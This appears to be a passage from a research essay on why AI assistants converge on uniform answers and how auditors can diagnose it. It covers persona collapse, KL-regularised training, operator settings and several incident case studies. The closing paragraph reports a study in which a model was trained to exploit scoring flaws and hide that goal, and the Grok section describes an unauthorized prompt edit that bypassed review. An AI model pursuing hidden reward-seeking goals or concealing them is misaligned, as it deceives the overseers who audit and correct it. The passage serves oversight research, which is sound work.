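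Answers can also be uniform in stance. For each of 1,280 personal situations posted on Reddit, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared the top-rated human reply with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge scored each reply on how comforting or challenging it was, and on whether it helped the person see the situation realistically and make their own choices.

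The two scores sort replies into five approaches, which Kumar and colleagues call personas. A Healer is supportive and helps the person think, while a Stoic challenges them constructively. A Technician gives neutral, practical help. An Enabler comforts without helping the person face the situation, and a Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

The judge classified 91.3% to 99.8% of the models' replies as Healer, compared with 46.2% of human replies. The effective number of personas was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for people. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing "persona collapse".

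These numbers depend heavily on the judge. The table shows the percentage of replies that each of three AI judges classed as Healer:

| Judge | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.5 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 65.4 |

The models are at least 41 points above people whichever judge is used, but the near-total uniformity appears mainly when GPT-5.4-nano is the judge. Its labels exactly matched one researcher's only 73% of the time on comfort and 47% on the other score. The Healer category is also broad, since it includes emotionally neutral replies that help the person reflect.

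As with the teachers' comments on essays, some of the human variety must come from having many writers, but that can't easily explain how human replies changed with the situation. People gave something other than a Healer reply to 26% of posts about domestic violence, and to 93% of posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. GPT-5.1 did so for no more than 1.1% of posts in any of the 14 contexts. The posts differ in many ways at once, so this is not a paired test, but comforting a victim of violence is plainly different from comforting someone who has behaved badly.

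Kumar and colleagues then tried to restore the variety by training a small open model, Olmo-3-7B, to imitate human replies. The effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for people, so an auditor who looked only at diversity would have recorded a success. But where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomer replies. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitation model above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want to hear and for what would help in the long run.

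A second approach worked better. The model wrote its own replies, learned from the ones whose approach was closest to the human reply, and then had further training on the quality of its advice. Another 159 raters ranked the retrained model above the original 56% of the time for long-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal. They also considered its advice somewhat more likely to cause harm, which the AI judges had not predicted. The raters were judging advice to other people, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for it.

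The original model probably had the information it needed to vary its replies. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it began to reply. The classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but the model offered one in only 5% of them. This doesn't prove that the model could have used the information, because a classifier given only the words of the request, before the model had processed them, did nearly as well overall at picking the right approach.

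### When sensitivity is only noise

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong response to a relevant fact, which has so far counted in an assistant's favour, can also be a weakness. The paper uses a US survey in which the same people reported in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They chose from four answers, and 41% chose a different one in 2009.

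They described 800 of these households to seven recent models twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and kept every other fact the same. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the difference.

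Someone may tick a neighbouring box on a different day without having changed their mind. If the assistant then recommends a different investment plan, it is responding to noise, but an ordinary paired test would count the change as excellent input sensitivity.

To estimate how far the advice should move, Bakshi and colleagues borrowed a formula from classical test theory, which treats an answer as a true attitude plus random error. Let ρ be the correlation between the two answers, and R² the share of the variation in answers that the client's age, wealth and other facts predict. The part of an unexpected answer that an adviser should believe is

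λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If a client's circumstances suggest level 2 on the four-level scale and the client ticks level 3, the best estimate of their attitude is about 2.33.

By this standard the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much. The estimate assumes that the differences between the two answers were random error, although the 2008 financial crisis came between the surveys and may have changed people's attitudes. It also assumes that a model told the answer is very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude. If the answer's reliability were 0.8, higher than any Bakshi and colleagues know of for a single question of this kind, advice from six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too much, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's would move by about the right amount. The movement itself does not depend on these assumptions,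 and it was 11 to 18 points in a separate group who answered twice within six months, with no crisis in between.

The same models could also give completely uniform advice. Bakshi and colleagues took another 100 households and paired each with every answer on a risk scale from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth. A search for identical advice would flag these answers, but they may be what people who refuse all risk asked for.

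Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable made the advice steadier for most of them, but largely by moving all clients towards a middling plan. The average stock allocation they recommended to clients who had said they would take no financial risk rose from 4% to 22%, which made the advice worse for those who meant what they said.

Asking the client worked much better than the warning. In a scripted test, a one-level change in the client's answer moved the recommendation by 33.5 points on average. When the model first asked about the change and the client said they had picked the wrong statement, the recommendation ended up only 1.9 points from where it would have been without the mistake. When the client said the change was deliberate, the models followed it fully, whereas the warning had halved their response to such a change. Real clients will be less clear than a script,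 and a real assistant may not ask. Even so, an auditor should test assistants with the answers one person gives on two occasions, and should not mark an assistant down for asking a question before recommending a plan.

### Human financial advisers

Human advisers also give similar plans to different people. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 10,000 advisers at four Canadian financial institutions and their 800,000 clients. The advisers took some account of clients' risk tolerance, since the least tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolios in risky assets and the most tolerant about 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income and the other recorded characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in the share clients held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%.

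Cautious people might choose cautious advisers, so Foerster and colleagues also looked at clients who had changed adviser. After they controlled for everything that stayed constant about each client, the adviser's identity still raised the explained variation from 30% to 45%. The best predictor of a client's risk-taking was how much risk the adviser took with their own money.

Ross and Lo's surrogate predicted 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's advice on stocks from the client's profile, versus 13% for human advisers. The comparison is rough, because the human figure reflects what Canadian clients actually held, and real clients differ less than ones invented to cover every possibility. But a study by Rumpf and colleagues, which Bakshi and colleagues cite, found that a language model's advice responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' did. This evidence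 suggests that the models' weakness is a narrow reliance on what clients say about risk, and that their advice may well depend more on the client than human advisers' does.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, found the opposite pattern when they gave descriptions of the same ten fictional clients to 190 professional advisers and to versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. The descriptions included wealth, experience and lifestyle, and the advisers and models had to infer each client's attitude to risk from them. The models' recommended portfolios were safer than the professionals' and fell within a narrower range. Models may respond strongly to a stated preference and weakly to one they have to infer, which would explain both results, but neither study tests this.

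Baeckström and Matkovskyy also included details of a human adviser in one version of the prompt, such as the adviser's age and own investments, which should make no difference to the client's plan. Gemini's recommendations shifted towards the adviser's own portfolio, most strongly at the riskiest end, while ChatGPT's hardly changed.

Advisers who put all their clients into similar, expensive portfolios may do so because they believe in those investments, rather than for the commission. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) compares clients' accounts with the personal accounts of 3,276 advisers at two Canadian firms. The advisers invested their own money much as they told their clients to. They bought expensive, actively managed funds and chased recent winners, and after fees and an adjustment for risk they lost about 3% a year, as their clients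 did. The advisers mostly went on investing this way after leaving the industry, so they weren't doing it to win over clients.

Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that much of the advice was "well-meaning, but misguided", and that rules against conflicts of interest would not fix it. Advisers could be sincere and still give advice that didn't suit the client. Similarly, proving that an assistant's advice is uniform and harmful does not show that the model is pursuing anyone's interest at the user's expense.

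Inspecting human advisers' own savings settled the question for them, but a model has no savings to inspect. A paired test can still examine one possible motive. If a bank's assistant recommends the bank's own fund to everyone, the auditor can request the same plans from the same model without the bank's system prompt. If the recommendation disappears, the bank's instructions probably caused it; otherwise, the auditor has to look for the cause in the model itself.

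## Ordinary reasons why language models repeat themselves

An assistant can recommend the same plan to almost everyone even when every check on it has worked as intended. Training may favour one acceptable answer over others that are nearly as good, operators choose settings that reduce variety, and some answers should be the same for everyone. These causes produce false positives, which are cases flagged when oversight has not failed. Most of these causes leave traces that an auditor can look for.

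### How reinforcement learning narrows answers

Suppose someone asks for a simple first investment, and three answers are acceptable: a stock fund, a mixed fund and a bond fund. Before reinforcement learning, the model recommends these 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Their reward scores are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. If training only maximised the average score, the ideal model would recommend the mixed fund every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that maximising reward alone unavoidably leads to this kind of collapse.

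Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL is the sum of new × ln(new/old) over all the answers, so it is zero if nothing has changed. The model that does best on this combined measure gives each answer y the probability

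new(y) = old(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the answer's score and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the stock fund gets a weight of 0.5 × exp(0.8) = 1.11, the mixed fund 0.74 and the bond fund 0.40. Dividing each by their total gives the fourth column of this table:

| Answer | Score | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock fund | 0.8 | 50% | 49.4% | 18.2% |
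| Mixed fund | 0.9 | 30% | 32.7% | 80.8% |
| Bond fund | 0.7 | 20% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The model hardly changes under the heavier penalty, but under the lighter one the mixed fund goes from being the second most common answer to making up four answers in five, and the chance that two answers match rises from 0.38 to 0.69. All three funds were acceptable, and when ranked by score, each was only a tenth of a point from the next.

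In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain why such small gaps matter. Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels Z and leaves the old ratio multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in score. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.1 when β is 1 and by 7.4 when β is 0.05. When β is 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, it multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. They conclude that successfully optimizing the training objective can itself cause a model to collapse.

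If two answers have the same score, the formula doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to print either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula doesn't explain the runs that ended on 2, so the training process seems to add some narrowing of its own. This is probably because a model learns from a limited number of its own answers, and an answer that stops appearing can't earn any reward. When the researchers raised the score of good answers that the original model rarely gave, many runs kept both numbers in nearly equal shares.

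*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) instead uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the original model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but at β = 0.001 the bond fund's would be so small that no user would ever see that answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more clearly that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the penalty only counteracts it.

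The formula also applies to each request separately, so it explains why the 25-year-old might get the same plan every time. The retiree's request mentions her debt, so a different plan could score best for it. If she gets the 25-year-old's plan anyway, the reward signal must have scored it highly for her too, or the model must have failed to learn the difference. A paired test therefore separates harmless narrowing from the kind that hurts the retiree.

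An auditor can also check whether the narrowing is general by asking about things nobody has a stake in. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a forum post, reports that Qwen3 chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. If an assistant keeps giving the same weekday, the same city and the same investment plan, its training has probably narrowed its answers in general. If it varies its other answers but always names one company's fund, the auditor should look for a cause specific to that fund.

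### The preference for familiar text

Often several answers to a prompt are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate answers for training then favour familiar text. They used a dataset in which people had rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately, and took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness. They measured familiarity by the probability a base model assigned to each response. The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated effect of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another, each with a margin of 0.07.

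Predictable text may also be clearer, which would be a good reason for raters to prefer it. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't rule this out, so the estimates may include a preference for clarity as well as for familiarity.

To show what this preference does in training, Zhang and colleagues write the score as an answer's true quality plus α × ln old(y), where α is the strength of the preference. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

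new(y) ∝ old(y)^γ × exp(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the three funds are equally good and α is four times β, so that γ is 5. Raising the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fifth power and rescaling cuts the mixed fund to 7.1% and the bond fund to 0.9%. The stock fund rises from 50% to 91.9%, although nobody thinks it is better than the others. We can't predict γ for a real assistant from the measured values of α, because α depends on the rating scale and γ also depends on the developer's choice of β.

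Models can still give the other answers if asked differently. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. When asked directly for a US state, models kept naming California and Texas, but the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated for the states were close to how often each appears in a large collection of training text. But the probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers, and sometimes did worse.

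Either request works for an audit. The auditor can ask for five plans for the retiree and check whether any of them pays the hospital first. If one does, the model was able to produce a suitable plan but didn't give it by default, which is what narrowing would cause. This doesn't clear the developer, because a model trained on a faulty reward signal could also still be able to produce other plans.

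### How much of the narrowing comes from post-training

Both of these explanations place the narrowing in the stages of training that use scores or ratings. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that it begins earlier. They gave four open models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* at successive stages of post-training. After the imitation stage, before the models were trained on any preference or reward data, answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised this only modestly. The requests that produced the most uniform answers also stayed much the same from one stage to the next, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994.

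A similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence by itself, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between answers with different ideas. Fortier and colleagues found stronger evidence by counting metaphors. They trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned their five test subjects of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The examples taught the model only how to answer, but it then repeatedly used one image for each subject except hope.

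Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each subject to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used food, such as comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. They conclude that imitation training can reveal and amplify a favourite but not introduce one, though in their own experiments the model learned the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies.

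Finally, they tested base models with no post-training. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, Llama used a river in 87% of its completions. With the same opening, the Olmo 3 base model used a thief in 85%.

These results show that a base model can already strongly favour certain outputs, but they don't show where it learned to do so. Recent web text contains a lot of chatbot output, and a cheerful opening may lead the model to imitate it. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online summary, argues that models without preference training have picked up ChatGPT's habits because its output is so widespread. If so, the sameness still comes from post-training, but of another developer's model. As a telltale sign of this, a commenter in the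 forum discussion *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* mentions models from other companies describing themselves as trained by OpenAI.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, put more weight on the training data. They studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model after each stage and in several versions. The Think version learned to reason by imitating examples from two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's imitation stage and then imitated answers from a wider range of sources. Both then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero versions skipped straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

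| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same stages but lost diversity at different points. Instruct regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost at the imitation stage, probably because Instruct's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affect when and how sharply a model loses diversity, although both versions ended up about equally diverse.

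In both studies, much of the narrowing happens before reinforcement learning begins, so rewards can't be the whole explanation. Fortier and colleagues think the imitation data mostly uncover favourites that were already there, whereas Karouzos and colleagues report that the choice of data changes the result considerably. Part of the disagreement comes from scale, since the metaphor experiments changed a few examples at a time and the Olmo comparison involved millions. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes to the whole dataset.

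They also treat the base model differently. The Olmo percentages are measured relative to the base model's diversity, but in the metaphor experiments that diversity depended heavily on how the request was worded, so Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of stages. Some of the 62% loss may therefore come from how the request to the base model was worded.

The RL-Zero versions of Olmo kept 93% of their diversity, which also seems to contradict the theory of GX-Chen and colleagues, because Olmo's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty and so should cause the most collapse. Lambert notes in course slides on reinforcement learning that the theory's formula holds only when training includes the penalty. Without the penalty, the theory still predicts collapse in a perfectly trained model, but RL-Zero was far from perfectly trained. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school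 maths problems at the first attempt, while Think solved 93%. The theory gives the direction in which training changes a model, and the RL-Zero versions had not changed much. The theory also fits the metaphor results quite well, since equal rewards preserve whatever preferences the model started with.

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. A model that gets half its sums wrong gives more varied answers than one that gets nearly all of them right. Karouzos and colleagues removed this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on one coding test less than 10% did. An auditor should likewise leave out unsuitable plans before concluding that a newer model offers too little choice.

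Varied wording can hide a loss of diversity in meaning. When Think wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which helps explain why a developer would accept the loss of diversity.

These causes don't make narrowing inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared the collision probability of models' answers, which is the chance that two answers to the same question match, with that of human answers. On three large surveys, three of four small models started with typical model-to-human ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so their answers matched too often. On programming tasks the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Training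 on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Such training would make an assistant's plans about as varied as human ones, but it wouldn't necessarily give each client the right plan.

A developer can find where a repeated answer came from by sending the same investment request to a saved copy of the model from each training stage. If the base model already tends to recommend putting four-fifths in stocks when prompted to respond as an assistant, the later reward signal did not introduce the plan. If the plan first becomes dominant after a particular stage, the developer should examine that stage's data and scores. Outsiders can do this only with models like Olmo, whose developers publish the intermediate versions.

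### Causes outside the model

An operator can also make a varied model repetitive, most simply through a shared system prompt. The closest evidence on the size of this effect is the metaphor experiment, where the images were varied until four words of shared text made 87% of them rivers. A finished assistant may react less strongly than a base model. If the system prompt is the cause, the sameness should start on the day the operator changed it and be absent from other products built on the same model. The instruction may still be a bad one, but the auditor would know that it came from the operator.

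Operators also set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. With the three funds at 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.2 means raising them to the fifth power, which gives 91.9%, 7.1% and 0.9%. These are exactly the shares that the preference for familiar text produced earlier, so counting answers can't distinguish the operator's setting from the effect of training. (In a real model, the program applies the temperature to each word, or piece of a word, in turn.)

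An auditor who can change the temperature can raise it as a test. If variety returns at a normal setting, that suggests the operator had chosen a low temperature. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, changing the temperature makes almost no difference to a model that training has severely narrowed.

Some operators save computing costs by storing an answer and reusing it when another user asks the same question, which produces identical answers. If two newly generated answers had a 95% chance of agreeing on each successive word, they would agree on all 300 words of a plan about twice in ten million attempts. A temperature near zero can also produce exact copies, but we would expect only a stored answer to arrive much faster than usual and keep the same wording after the operator has switched models. Some storage systems match questions by meaning instead of exact text. Such a system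 could treat the retiree's long question as equivalent to the 25-year-old's and send the retiree a plan written for someone else. That error would come from the storage system and not the model, but it would still be a fault in the product.

Assistants that search the web may read the same pages and repeat them. Ross and Lo's finding that web search made one model's portfolios more alike is consistent with this. But even when models search the web, their answers may be alike for another reason. In the forum discussion *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user asked three companies' models for their top fact about the ocean, and all three said that it produces at least half of the world's oxygen. OpenAI's and Google's models had searched the web, but Anthropic's chose the same fact from a list it wrote without searching. An auditor can compare the pages each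 answer cites, then repeat the requests with search turned off. If the answers are still alike, the search results did not cause the similarity.

### Sameness that is intended

Whether answers should vary depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. A maths problem should also get the same final answer, but the method can vary. Stories can differ meaningfully in plot or genre, for example, and advice can differ in the perspectives it offers.

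They tested these definitions by having 22 people judge whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. The judgments of AI judges that used the definition for each type of request had a correlation of 0.90 or more with the human majority. For embedding similarity, the correlation was about 0.8 overall but only 0.43 on questions with one correct answer, where two sentences can be worded differently and state the same fact.

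Treating all repetition as a defect can introduce errors. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or used general prompts for diversity, models averaged about two different answers in five attempts at questions with only one correct answer, so at least one was wrong. Prompts that accounted for the type of request kept the leading commercial models to one answer on these questions and still increased variety elsewhere.

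However, a consistent answer can still be wrong. On a test built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models converged on the misconception. If an assistant tells every user the same tax allowance, the auditor should check the figure against the tax authority's website.

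The classification also needs an addition before it can help with the retiree's case. It compares several answers to one request and, when the request is for advice, counts different perspectives as a success. By that standard, an assistant that offered her five different plans would do well even if four of them left her unable to pay the hospital. Her plan should differ from the 25-year-old's because her circumstances differ, not for the sake of variety.

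Equal treatment requires a model to give two people the same answer when the difference between them is irrelevant. If sameness is intended for this reason, the answers in a paired test will stay the same when only the surname changes but differ when the person's debts change.

Some text should be identical even for people with very different needs. A company may want every user who mentions suicide to see a crisis message that specialists have approved. Such messages, like the required risk warnings under investment plans, usually have fixed wording, appear whenever a particular subject comes up, and match a written policy that the operator can produce. The auditor should still check that the notice fits the user, since a crisis message with an American telephone number is little use to someone in Kenya. The notice should also accompany the advice, not replace it. The retiree and the 25-year-old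 can receive the same warning that stocks may fall, but the retiree's warning should not appear under a plan to put four-fifths of her money in stocks.

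## Cases in which repetition led to a fault

Companies and researchers have traced strange, recurring content in AI answers to a badly designed reward signal, an edit that skipped review and, in one experiment, a fault the researchers had planted. They could rarely identify the cause from the repeated words alone, so it matters who noticed the repetition and what other evidence they used.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

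The fullest account is OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

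These figures did not look especially alarming to OpenAI at the time. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. If "goblin" had appeared in 1 in 10,000 answers before the launch and 2.75 in 10,000 afterwards, an outsider would have needed about 125,000 answers from each period for the rise to be 3.2 standard errors, as in the earlier example of a phrase count.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that the goblins were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives their relative rates:

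- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

The rate of goblin mentions was about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up an internet trend.

Comparing groups can also take far fewer answers than comparing months. If 2.75 in 10,000 answers mentioned a goblin overall, about 15 of 2,000 Nerdy answers would mention one, and probably none of 2,000 other answers would. An outsider could have run this comparison by switching personalities in the settings, but this would not have revealed the cause.

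OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

A reward signal with no bias toward creatures would favour them in about half the datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased signal would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. That would be only moderately strong evidence by itself, because OpenAI chose this signal because it stood out from others. With more datasets, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

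OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred. An undiscovered second cause could also explain the parallel rise, but OpenAI describes a way the habit could have spread. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so a habit strengthened by reinforcement learning can enter the data that models learn to imitate. When OpenAI searched this data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

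In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a habit spreads by training small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then testing them under others. Llama 3.1 8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in an average of 50.5% under other prompts. But a model trained as a "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, mentioned goblins mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

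This result complicates OpenAI's account, since it suggests that a habit learned by a playful character doesn't automatically spread to the ordinary assistant. A further experiment makes the account more plausible. Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it again under particular prompts. Across three prompts, the average gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Similarly, once goblins had entered OpenAI's general training data, later training on the Nerdy personality might have affected every user. However, the small models learned by imitation, whereas OpenAI's goblins began with reinforcement learning.

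The same researchers also contained the habit by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. After Llama was trained with this penalty under the helpful-assistant prompt, its average goblin rate under other prompts was 6.1% instead of 50.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 fell when the personality disappeared, but that drop could have misled anyone watching only the overall count, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit. According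 to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This was a mild oversight failure. OpenAI meant the reward signal to encourage a playful style, but it encouraged particular words instead. The problem did not show up as a sudden drop in an evaluation score, and the first count showed the symptom but not the cause. It was also misalignment in a weak sense, because training had pushed the model towards something its developers did not intend. A goblin metaphor does little harm, but a reward signal could reinforce a particular investment plan in the same way.

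### Gambling adverts in ChatGPT

Another recurring oddity in OpenAI's products has no confirmed cause. 爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, discusses why ChatGPT keeps putting fragments of pornography and gambling adverts in conversation titles. Developers first noticed similar fragments in late January 2026, when Codex mixed Chinese gambling adverts into its messages and code during very long sessions. In February, a developer asked a GPT-5.2 model to use a software tool, and it produced gambling slogans instead. The developer had turned off web search, and the system prompt contained no such text.

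Users around the world reported the problem on OpenAI's support forum. According to 爱范儿, staff merged discussions and closed new threads for about half a year. On July 25 OpenAI's support team acknowledged the problem and said it expected a future model update to fix it. By mid-August the adverts were appearing in ordinary users' conversation titles.

The outlet suspects that spam phrases entered the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of text fragments from which it builds its answers. This would explain why complete advertising phrases appear where they make no sense, but it is the outlet's own inference. If the timeline is right, the main oversight failure was in how the company followed up on users' reports of the fault. Nothing suggests that the model advertised casinos in pursuit of a goal, so there is little reason to call it misaligned.

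### Grok's replies about South Africa

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of the questions that prompted these replies. One user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, another asked about a baseball player's salary history, and a third asked about a wrestling match. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

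Users noticed first and posted screenshots. They could spot the fault without a similarity score because each reply was plainly out of place, and seeing several together showed that the problem was recurring. The television network CNBC then questioned Grok and got similar replies. The episode lasted a few hours.

xAI traced it to an edit to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the edit unauthorized. It had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it, according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat. xAI promised further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and began publishing its system prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

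Grok's own explanations conflicted. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, it said no. An auditor could not have told from these answers alone which was right.

The evidence for the cause comes mostly from xAI, which had an interest in blaming one person's unauthorized edit rather than company policy. But the timing supports a prompt change. A new model version could also have caused the behavior to start abruptly, but that would not explain as well why the same strange subject appeared and disappeared within hours.

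Change control failed. By xAI's account, an employee bypassed a rule meant to stop such edits. The company had already had a warning in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that incident on an employee's unapproved prompt change. If both explanations are true, one person could still change the prompt without approval three months later. Monitoring was also weak, since xAI responded by setting up a round-the-clock team to deal with answers that its automated systems miss.

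Grok is harder to call misaligned because it was apparently following an instruction in its prompt, even though users did not want these replies and xAI says that it did not either. Correcting the prompt was enough to stop the replies, whereas OpenAI had to change its training to deal with the goblins.

### A hidden objective planted by researchers

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to seek reward by exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that goal. They then challenged teams of auditors who did not know the goal to find it. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

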